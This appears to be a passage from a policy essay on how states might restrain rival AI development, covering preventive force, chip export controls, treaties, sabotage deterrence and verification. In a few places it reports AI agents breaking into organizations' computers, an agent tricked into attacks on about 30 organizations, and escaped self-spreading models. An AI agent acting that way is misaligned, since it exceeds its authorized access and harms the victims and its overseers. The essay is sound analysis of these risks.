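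### Iran in 2025

The evidence against Iran was stronger. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its obligations to inspectors. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, far above the level used in ordinary power reactors and a short technical step from weapons grade. Israel attacked the next day, and on June 22 the United States bombed three nuclear sites.

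Inspectors had confirmed much of Iran's capacity to build a nuclear weapon, but its intention to build one was still in dispute. In March the US director of national intelligence had told Congress that US intelligence agencies did not believe Iran was building a weapon. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. American and Iranian negotiators had planned to meet on June 15, which makes it hard to call Israel's attack a last resort. Israel could answer that an enemy's final decision to build a bomb might be impossible to detect in time.

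By Luban's standard, Israel had a much stronger case than the United States. Iran's leaders had long called for Israel's disappearance, and Iran had fired missiles at Israel twice in 2024. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defense, which lets a state help the victim of an armed attack. This covers a strike on nuclear sites only if the earlier attacks and the nuclear program belong to one continuing conflict. The Council had not authorized either country's action, so Evans's formula would have required far more evidence of an imminent threat.

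Early American estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's program ranged from a few months to about two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. The strikes therefore delayed the program but left the attackers with less information about it. This tradeoff would probably be worse with AI, because a frightened government can copy a model's weights to another site much more easily than it can move a uranium plant.

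Iraq had responded similarly when Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, starting a larger, secret weapons program that inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), the political scientist Scott Silverstone says that most countries that attacked to escape a future danger created a greater one, because the attack left the other side more hostile and eager for revenge. Henry Kissinger observed in *The Rules on Preventive Force* that the United States did not attack the Soviet or Chinese nuclear programs as they emerged, even in periods of deep hostility. Both countries became nuclear powers, and neither has used a nuclear weapon in war. This shows that a hostile state can possess a terrible technology without using it, but it is only weak evidence about AI, since it may partly reflect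 luck.

### What to judge a state by

Past aggression is good evidence of how a government might use powerful AI against its neighbors, but much weaker evidence of whether its engineers can keep a model under control. This evidence also goes out of date, as it did for Germany and Japan after 1945.

A state's treaty record is a better guide to whether it will keep a promise if its past promises were similar. The Soviet Union largely kept to the limits it agreed with the United States in the 1970s on missile launchers, which American satellites could count. In the same decade it joined the treaty against biological weapons, where cheating was hard to detect, while secretly building the largest biological weapons program in history. A promise not to train a certain AI model may resemble the biological weapons treaty more than the missile agreement, since outsiders cannot easily see what a data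 center is being used for.

Because every major power keeps military secrets, a state's silence about its AI work shows only that it is secretive, unless it had promised to disclose that work. A false declaration is much stronger evidence of untrustworthiness. If a government says that a data center does weather forecasting and inspectors discover a frontier training run, others have a specific reason to stop relying on its declarations.

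A state's control over its own developers matters because companies do most frontier development. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly allow others to use its territory against the rights of other states. A government that knows its companies' agents are attacking foreign computers and does nothing might violate this general duty. Judged by control over developers, the United States would have been the first suspect in 2026, when OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health portal and no federal law let an agency stop a dangerous model before release. If a government lacks the power to control its developers, other states can reasonably ask it to pass a law granting that power, but they would need much stronger grounds to justify coercion.

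### Whether democracy predicts trustworthy conduct

Politicians mention form of government more than any other criterion, but research on whether democracies keep their promises is mixed. Brett Ashley Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) found that democracies were less likely than other states to violate their alliances. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch's *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004) reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that changing majorities make promises harder to keep. Beth Simmons's 2000 study of monetary commitments found that countries with a strong rule of law were more likely to comply. Independent courts may therefore be a better sign of trustworthiness than elections.

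Democracies have also deceived others about dangerous technology. In its 1974 nuclear test, India used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful explosion, but Canada regarded it as a breach of trust.

Democracy probably helps most in making states candid about AI accidents. American reporters, courts and employees have exposed facts that officials and companies wanted to keep quiet. Democracy offers less assurance that a government will keep an unpopular limit after an election, or that it will use an overwhelming advantage gently against foreigners, who cannot vote. Nobody can test these predictions directly yet, because no binding agreement limits how capable a state's AI may become.

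Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is most plausible as a claim about power. An authoritarian government with far better AI could make its rule at home permanent and coerce other countries, and no opposition party could stop it. But a democracy that builds such AI may not stay democratic, because the AI could enable a coup. His claim is also little help with accidents, because an escaped model would be as dangerous whichever country it came from. He accepts this in practice, since he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls.

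China's government rejects the classification itself. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative holds that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or social system, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others for ideological reasons. This position protects poorer countries from exclusion. But an equal right to develop AI does not include a right to endanger everyone else with it, and the position also protects Beijing from scrutiny of what it might do with AI.

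Many governments outside both camps share the suspicion of selective rules. In 2000 the Group of 77, which represents most developing countries, rejected any right of humanitarian intervention, saying it had no basis in the UN Charter. In 2004 Evans warned that large and proud countries such as India would resist a system that gave them permanent second-rate status. In 2024 more than 140 states sponsored a Chinese resolution in the UN General Assembly on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. A country that might be harmed by an American or Chinese AI accident, and has no control over either, has good reason to want inspections in both countries.

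### When each power applies the test to the other

An argument for overriding untrustworthy states is available to every state that distrusts another. American and Chinese officials could each build a case from the same criteria:

| Criterion | An American case against China | A Chinese case against the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Form of government | No election or independent court can remove its leaders | One president commands the armed forces and punished a developer that refused some military uses |
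| Treaty record | It rejected a 2016 ruling under the treaty on the law of the sea | It left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, while inspectors were confirming Iran's compliance |
| Concealment | It reveals little about its military AI | It classifies much of its own and had not published its framework for testing models by October 2026 |
| Past aggression | It invaded Vietnam in 1979 | It invaded Iraq in 2003 |
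| Control over developers | Its companies publish weights that nobody can recall | Its companies' agents broke into other organizations' computers in 2026 |

One state's case may be better than the other's. An American can point out that a US court ruled against the government for punishing Anthropic, and that nothing similar would be likely in China. But if each state may act on its own finding that the other is untrustworthy, neither has to establish that its case is better. A principle that justifies an American attack on a Chinese laboratory then also appears to justify a Chinese attack on an American one, and each side has a further reason to attack because the other may strike first.

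In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to "trample" them, meaning destroy them as independent states. Rivals that expect to be trampled may risk a preventive war to stop American AI development. They may feel threatened even if private companies do the work. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as an extension of American state power.

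A state's good behavior today is limited evidence that it will show restraint later. Patell and Guest describe a power shift problem, in which an aggressive government behaves well while it is weak because the eventual gains from domination are so large. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a sincerely peaceful government changes its leaders or its intentions once it has overwhelming power. Suppose a government would lose 20 units of value in reputation by breaking a public promise, and gain 200 by using its advantage to dominate a rival. The promise then provides little assurance, even if everyone who made it was honest.

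They consider ways of making aggression more damaging to the aggressor or technically difficult, such as writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI model's behavior. It may be impossible to fully reassure a rival that is certain both that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. But a rival that is unsure whether such an advantage is possible or who will get it needs much less reassurance to prefer waiting to war. If the two powers want to avoid preventive conflict, each has a reason to accept constraints that it would also demand of the other.

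### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every state meant well, too many of them might act. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several parties can each take an action alone, the one with the most favorable view of it decides for everyone, so the group can often make a mistake that each party would rarely make.

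Suppose attacking a foreign AI project would be a mistake, and each of five states able to attack has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to do so. If their errors are independent, the chance that none attacks is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so the chance that at least one does is about 41 percent. With ten states, that chance would be about 65 percent.

As with two domestic bodies that must both approve an order, requiring agreement among states prevents some justified actions along with mistaken ones. The table assumes that each of the five states would correctly support a justified attack 80 percent of the time:

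| Who must agree | Chance of a mistaken attack | Chance of a justified attack |
|---|---|---|
| Any one state | 41 percent | Almost 100 percent |
| A majority of three | 0.9 percent | 94 percent |
| All five | 0.001 percent | 33 percent |

A majority rule works very well in this example, while unanimity prevents two thirds of the justified attacks. The Security Council veto has a similar effect to unanimity because any permanent member can block the others. The figures support a rule that requires broad agreement but gives no veto to the accused state or its closest ally. The UN Charter does not provide such a rule for the use of force against a permanent member.

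The benefit of a vote also depends on the governments' errors being independent. Before the Iraq war, American analysts relied heavily on claims about mobile biological laboratories that an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, had invented. German intelligence had interviewed him, but the Americans had not questioned him themselves. If five governments rely on one such source, they may all be wrong, and the chance of a mistaken majority returns to roughly 10 percent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that parties share their information before acting. To get the full benefit, states would have to share the original evidence and say where it came from, because five governments that exchange only conclusions may count the same mistake five times.

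The unilateralist's curse also applies to the decision to build a dangerous AI model. If five states can each train it, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one trains it is about 41 percent. If a government argues for restraining other states because they might wrongly judge a model safe, the same reasoning supports letting other states examine its own projects.

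## Ways of controlling another state's AI development

A government that distrusts another state's AI program can talk to that state, deny it chips, seek a treaty, threaten sabotage or use force. Justifying these measures requires very different evidence about the other state. A warning channel can be useful even between governments that distrust each other on almost everything, while an attack would require strong evidence of what a particular project is about to do.

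### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China's State Council called it the AI Dialogue, in announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides also expected to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

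Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported Bessent as saying they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This covers much more than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which said only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but outsiders can hardly check how an army makes its decisions. Interfax-Ukraine reported that Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation that could restrain AI. The dialogue is therefore unlikely to produce binding limits soon.

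The incident channel does not require either government to be trustworthy in general. If an escaped American model were attacking Chinese computers, Washington would have its own reasons to warn Beijing before Beijing mistook the incident for a deliberate attack. A government might send false reports or keep racing while it talks, but talking takes little effort, and a false report gives the rival evidence of which reports to ignore. Patell and Guest regard private assurances as "cheap talk", because an aggressive state can make them as easily as a peaceful one. They still value regular contact, partly because it can help a government learn whether a rival is considering preventive action.

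### Denying chips to China

American controls on chip exports to China rest mainly on a judgment about China's aims. US officials fear that China would use powerful AI for its military, and they seldom claim that Chinese engineers are careless. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license to send China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

The policy has since loosened in some ways and tightened in others. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reported that by November 2026 the government allowed Nvidia to sell its older H200 and H20 chips to vetted Chinese companies but barred sales of its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in one quarter, then stopped shipping them without saying why. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported that Trump suggested the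 United States might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once those chips were no longer the most advanced. Such sales would not stop China from building advanced AI, so the aim is apparently to keep it behind.

Some Chinese companies get around the controls by obtaining smuggled chips, and others by renting computing power in countries such as Malaysia. wallstreet-online's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes a US indictment alleging that smugglers used hair dryers to move serial number labels onto dummy servers. The Indian Express reports on a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If so, the controls failed to keep those chips from the developers, who evidently wanted them enough to evade the law.

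On November 16 the Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Data centers with American chips must also check their customers more carefully. Washington justifies this rule differently from its controls on China. It doubts that chips sent to the five countries will stay out of Chinese hands, but it does not accuse those countries of planning to misuse AI. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion.

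Nobody can measure exactly how much the controls have slowed China. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In July 2026, British and American government testers evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a corporate network. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that it completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. A shortage of chips could explain the gap, but so could differences in skill or data.

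Denying a state chips becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the controls leave China with a tenth of the computing power it would otherwise have, and its algorithms improve as fast as anyone's, it would reach a given ability about two years late at the lower rate and less than seven months late at the higher rate.

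The main objection to denial is that it drives China to build its own chip industry. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that when the United States kept the power to deny others its GPS satellite navigation service, Europe, Russia and China developed alternatives. If China did the same with chips, the United States could no longer cut off its supply and would have more trouble counting China's chips under a future treaty. Barnett nevertheless recommends controls on chipmaking equipment, because inspectors can monitor a few factories more easily than many. He notes that new chip manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Whether denial helps or harms a later treaty may therefore depend on whether the treaty is negotiated before China develops substitutes.

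### Country tiers and the security of allies

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. It gave eighteen close allies preferential access to chips, almost entirely cut off countries under arms embargoes, and capped the computing power that all other countries could import. It was also the first rule to put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it with another general framework.

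The middle tier included Poland, a NATO member, as well as Switzerland and Israel. None was a likely enemy, so their placement was weak evidence of how they would use AI. A country could raise its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, which let it show that it could stop diversion. The November 2026 rule singles out five countries and so avoids insulting most of the world, but it also relies on geography. A careful data center operator in Singapore needs a license because some other companies in the region are less careful.

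Denying access can also make allies less secure. In a draft that has not been peer-reviewed, Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defense, while attackers can get similar capabilities from published weights or ordinary commercial accounts. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into attacking about 30 organizations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The export order against Anthropic in June 2026 cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning. The French president said European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

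Defenders of denying access can reply that a dangerous model also helps attackers, so withholding it may protect allies more than it harms them. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings, and that much defensive work does not need a frontier model. They recommend negotiated guarantees of access. Allies could also store copies of open-weight models and run them on their own computers. However, the best open models are often Chinese, and the US government has reportedly considered restricting those too.

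### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Under the plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to a United Nations commission, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium mines. A State Department committee had reasoned that inspecting national programs would not be enough, because inspectors would have to judge what each government intended to do with its nuclear fuel. If no government could lawfully run a dangerous nuclear plant, finding one in a government's hands would itself prove a violation.

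Baruch added that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator, and that the United States would dispose of its bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up the veto. In December 1946 the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

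The two governments disagreed about who should take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to foreigners while the Americans still had a monopoly, whereas Gromyko's would have ended the monopoly before the Americans could see what the Soviet Union was building. Stalin was already pursuing a bomb with the help of spies, so he might have rejected any plan. An AI treaty faces the same problem, because the leader wants inspections before it gives up its lead and the follower wants the reverse. Small simultaneous steps would help. If each side gave up a tenth of its advantage at a time and paused for inspections, a state that cheated could gain only about a tenth before the other side stopped.

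### A treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a thousandth of what today's leading models use. Members would have to declare runs above 10²² and move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored data center. They would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or makes cheating on the treaty easier. People could keep using existing models.

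Sixteen H100s would need roughly five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which helps to explain the cluster limit. Anyone trying to cheat would therefore have to combine many small clusters or find a much more efficient method, so the draft restricts research as well as chips.

The draft assumes that its members distrust one another, so it applies the same limits to all of them and does not require a finding that any particular member is untrustworthy. Members would deny chips to states that refuse to join and could impose sanctions on them. If credible evidence showed that one of these states was pursuing superintelligence, members could resort to sabotage or force. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, thinks such measures might be enough against a few states. But the regime could become unworkable if those states held a large amount of untracked hardware.

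States outside the treaty could object that they never consented to it, and that under the UN Charter a treaty does not give its members a right to attack nonmembers. The treaty's defenders can reply that outsiders would endanger the members too, and could join on the same terms. This is a good argument for denying outsiders chips, which no state is obliged to sell, but a much weaker one for using force against them.

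The research restrictions are also harder to enforce than the limits on chips. Barnett suggests tracking and regularly interviewing researchers. He argues that few people can advance the frontier, so others would probably notice if a government moved many of them into a secret program. This monitoring would intrude on people who had done nothing wrong, and it would stop working once AI systems could do the research themselves. The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

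### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. They argue that any state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals, because it may either dominate them or lose control of the AI. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, with measures ranging from covert interference to physical attack. If every state expects this, none will try to race ahead. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

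MAIM does not depend on finding the other government malicious. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later wrote that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that a state might be able to earn such trust deliberately.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organization, argued that MAIM's comparison to nuclear deterrence is misleading. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate if attacked, while under MAIM it threatens to attack to prevent a rival from acquiring a technology. That resembles a strike on the Soviet bomb program in the 1940s more than the later nuclear standoff. Attacking a data center in a nuclear-armed state could also lead to war, and the attacker could not be sure of stopping a program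 spread over many sites.

Detection is another weakness. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments might miss a rival's breakthrough, or might attack over one that had not happened. David Abecassis of MIRI, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), questions whether the threshold for sabotage is clear and early enough. A rival may learn too late that an AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, but with a much earlier threshold, ordinary research might trigger an attack.

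Hendrycks and Khoja answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). On detection, they argue that a project near superintelligence would need huge data centers and many staff, which would be hard for foreign spies to miss, especially as AI companies have weak security. They say that nuclear powers have also had vague thresholds, and that rivals can make theirs clearer by talking. On escalation, they point to forms of sabotage far less severe than a military strike, and argue that frightened states would act even without a doctrine.

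The reply about detection is fairly strong for a project that needs enormous computing power, but it weakens as algorithms improve. The reply about escalation has a more basic problem. If a rival has a 70 percent chance of detecting the project in time, a 70 percent chance of being willing to act, and a 70 percent chance of succeeding if it acts, it will stop the project only about 34 percent of the time. A government that expects an overwhelming advantage may well accept those odds if it risks losing only a training run. A harsher punishment would be a stronger deterrent but would also be more likely to start a war.

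### Force against forbidden data centers

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, so they want a worldwide ban. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. If a state built a forbidden data center and ignored warnings, they think other powers should be willing to destroy it, even if that state might respond with nuclear weapons.

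Under this proposal, the attackers would have to show that a state was running a forbidden data center, but they would not have to judge the state's character. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that the ban must have no exceptions for governments or militaries. The ban would therefore bind the attackers too, though the ethical objections to preventive force still apply.

Critics object that the proposal risks a nuclear war to prevent a disaster that may never happen. Suppose a strike on a data center has a 5 percent chance of causing a war that kills a billion people, or 50 million expected deaths. If the data center has a 2 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, a strike that removed this danger would prevent 160 million expected deaths, more than it would cause. But if others would soon build the same system, the strike might remove only a quarter of the danger. It would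 then prevent 40 million expected deaths and cause 50 million. So even by Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, force makes sense only as part of a ban that works almost everywhere.

Leaders might also refuse to carry out such a threat. Barnett replies that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI programs would probably be worried enough to enforce the rule. This is plausible when the violator is a small state, but much less certain when the violator could destroy the enforcers' cities.

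### Verification in place of trust

A government that can check what a rival is doing has less need to judge whether the rival is trustworthy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how states could locate one another's AI chips, check that known chips were not being used for a large training run, and confirm that a tested model was the one in use. The paper assumes that well-funded governments would try to cheat.

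| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections and cameras | Declared chips that leave a data center | Undeclared sites, and what the chips are computing | Possible now, if the state grants access |
| Location signals from chips | Chips in the wrong place | Chips whose secret keys a cheat has extracted | Needs chips that better resist tampering |
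| Chip accounting | Gaps or false entries in records of chip use | Small training runs over many unmonitored sites | Needs a computing center that both sides trust |
| Hardware guarantees | Uses that break an agreed rule | Altered or unregistered chips | Needs development and an agreed design |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Possible now |

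In chip accounting, a data center records what its chips do, and an inspector repeats a sample of the recorded work elsewhere to check whether the results match. The inspector also has to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run. A stricter treaty, which sets a lower limit on the operations in a run, therefore needs much better accounting. Suppose a center operates 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. If the limit is 10²⁴ operations, a forbidden run takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so the records must account for nearly 97 percent of the time. If the limit is 10²⁶, the center could not finish a forbidden run even if it used every chip for the full 90 days.

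A simpler approach is to limit the data that can flow between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with slow outside connections could still answer users' questions but would be of little use in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the state's code, so the approach suits governments with secrets to protect.

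Hardware guarantees would build verification into the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a secure processor attached to each AI chip that would let outsiders verify claims about the chip's past and future behavior. It could also block forbidden uses. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of these guarantees in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Patell and Guest cite a later estimate of several years.

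A rival would also have to trust the processor itself. Aarne and Petrie note the suspicion that the US National Security Agency secretly weakened two American encryption standards. Each side could therefore supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. Inspectors could also thoroughly test one in every thousand finished devices. If a cheat had altered a thousand devices, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one altered device, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. If the cheat had altered only one, the chance would be 0.1 percent. Sampling therefore works better against a secret training run than against the theft of a model, which may require only one altered device.

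States have accepted intrusive inspections from enemies before. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, let each other inspect nuclear sites. But AI inspectors would have to confirm that military bases contained no secret data centers, and both governments might refuse to allow that. Inspectors also learn little about how a government will use the models a treaty allows, so other governments would still have to judge its aims.

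### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

In an August 2026 paper, Barnett examines whether governments could still stop dangerous AI development if they later decided they had to. He describes 15 ways they could lose that ability and considers five almost impossible to reverse: algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that need far less computing power, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of one, and the release of models that can survive and spread by themselves. Political obstacles, such as a refusal to accept inspections, are easier to reverse.

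His argument depends on how many more chips it takes to train a model than to run it. A frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors can therefore watch a limited number of large data centers before a model is trained, but may have to watch almost every small one afterward. Deleting the model would not solve this problem, because training produces many copies and a state has no known way to prove to a rival that it has deleted them all. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

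Barnett recommends that governments act early, because they may recognize the point of no return only after passing it. They would track chips, require new ones to report their location, monitor AI capabilities, and exchange information with rivals. He considers the cost relatively small and says these steps would not commit anyone to a halt.

Skeptics could answer that under this reasoning no government can safely wait, however weak the evidence, and that a system for tracking every advanced chip gives its operators lasting power. Barnett's employer also favors halting AI development. But several of the steps he proposes, such as reporting incidents and funding research on verification, would be useful even if the danger is modest. Mandatory location tracking is harder to justify without limits on who may see the data and how they may use it.

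### How a leading state could show restraint

A state that wants to restrain others also has to convince them that it will not use its own lead to overpower them. Patell and Guest say this requires signals that an aggressive government could not profitably imitate. Spending money just to show good intentions is a poor signal, because an aggressive United States would be willing to pay at least as much as a peaceful one. It would gain even more from persuading rivals not to attack before it had overwhelming power.

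A state can send a better signal by arranging to lose more if it later turns aggressive. In an escrow arrangement, a third party would hold American assets and keep or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. In the earlier example, in which a government would lose 20 units by breaking its promise and gain 200 by dominating a rival, the escrow would have to hold assets worth more than 180 units to change the government's decision. If powerful AI made the country ten times richer, the same assets might matter only a tenth as much to it.

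Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips for the escrow. The United States would keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to recover them by force, but it would then have to strike two targets at once. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the US government would be very unlikely to accept this today.

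Changes to American institutions would be easier to make. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike and on hearing more about secret weapons programs, so that a president who broke a promise of restraint would face more opposition. The rules would have to be worded carefully to cover attacks by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and end within hours. One earlier bill on war powers covered only combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were close.

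More ambitiously, the United States could make its AI systems unable or unwilling to help overpower another country. Patell and Guest think a firm guarantee of this is not yet possible, because developers cannot reliably prevent users from getting around a model's refusals, and rivals could not easily confirm that no secret model existed. A model might also invent something harmless that the military later turned into a weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits.

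Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve American interests, though some Americans would see reassuring rivals as an undue concession. Their reason is that a preventive war with another great power would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable instead of maximizing its chance of winning a nuclear war. Reassurance also may not have to be permanent. A rival that expects to catch up within five years needs protection only for those five years, and the United States could make a five-year promise of restraint credible much more easily than a permanent one.
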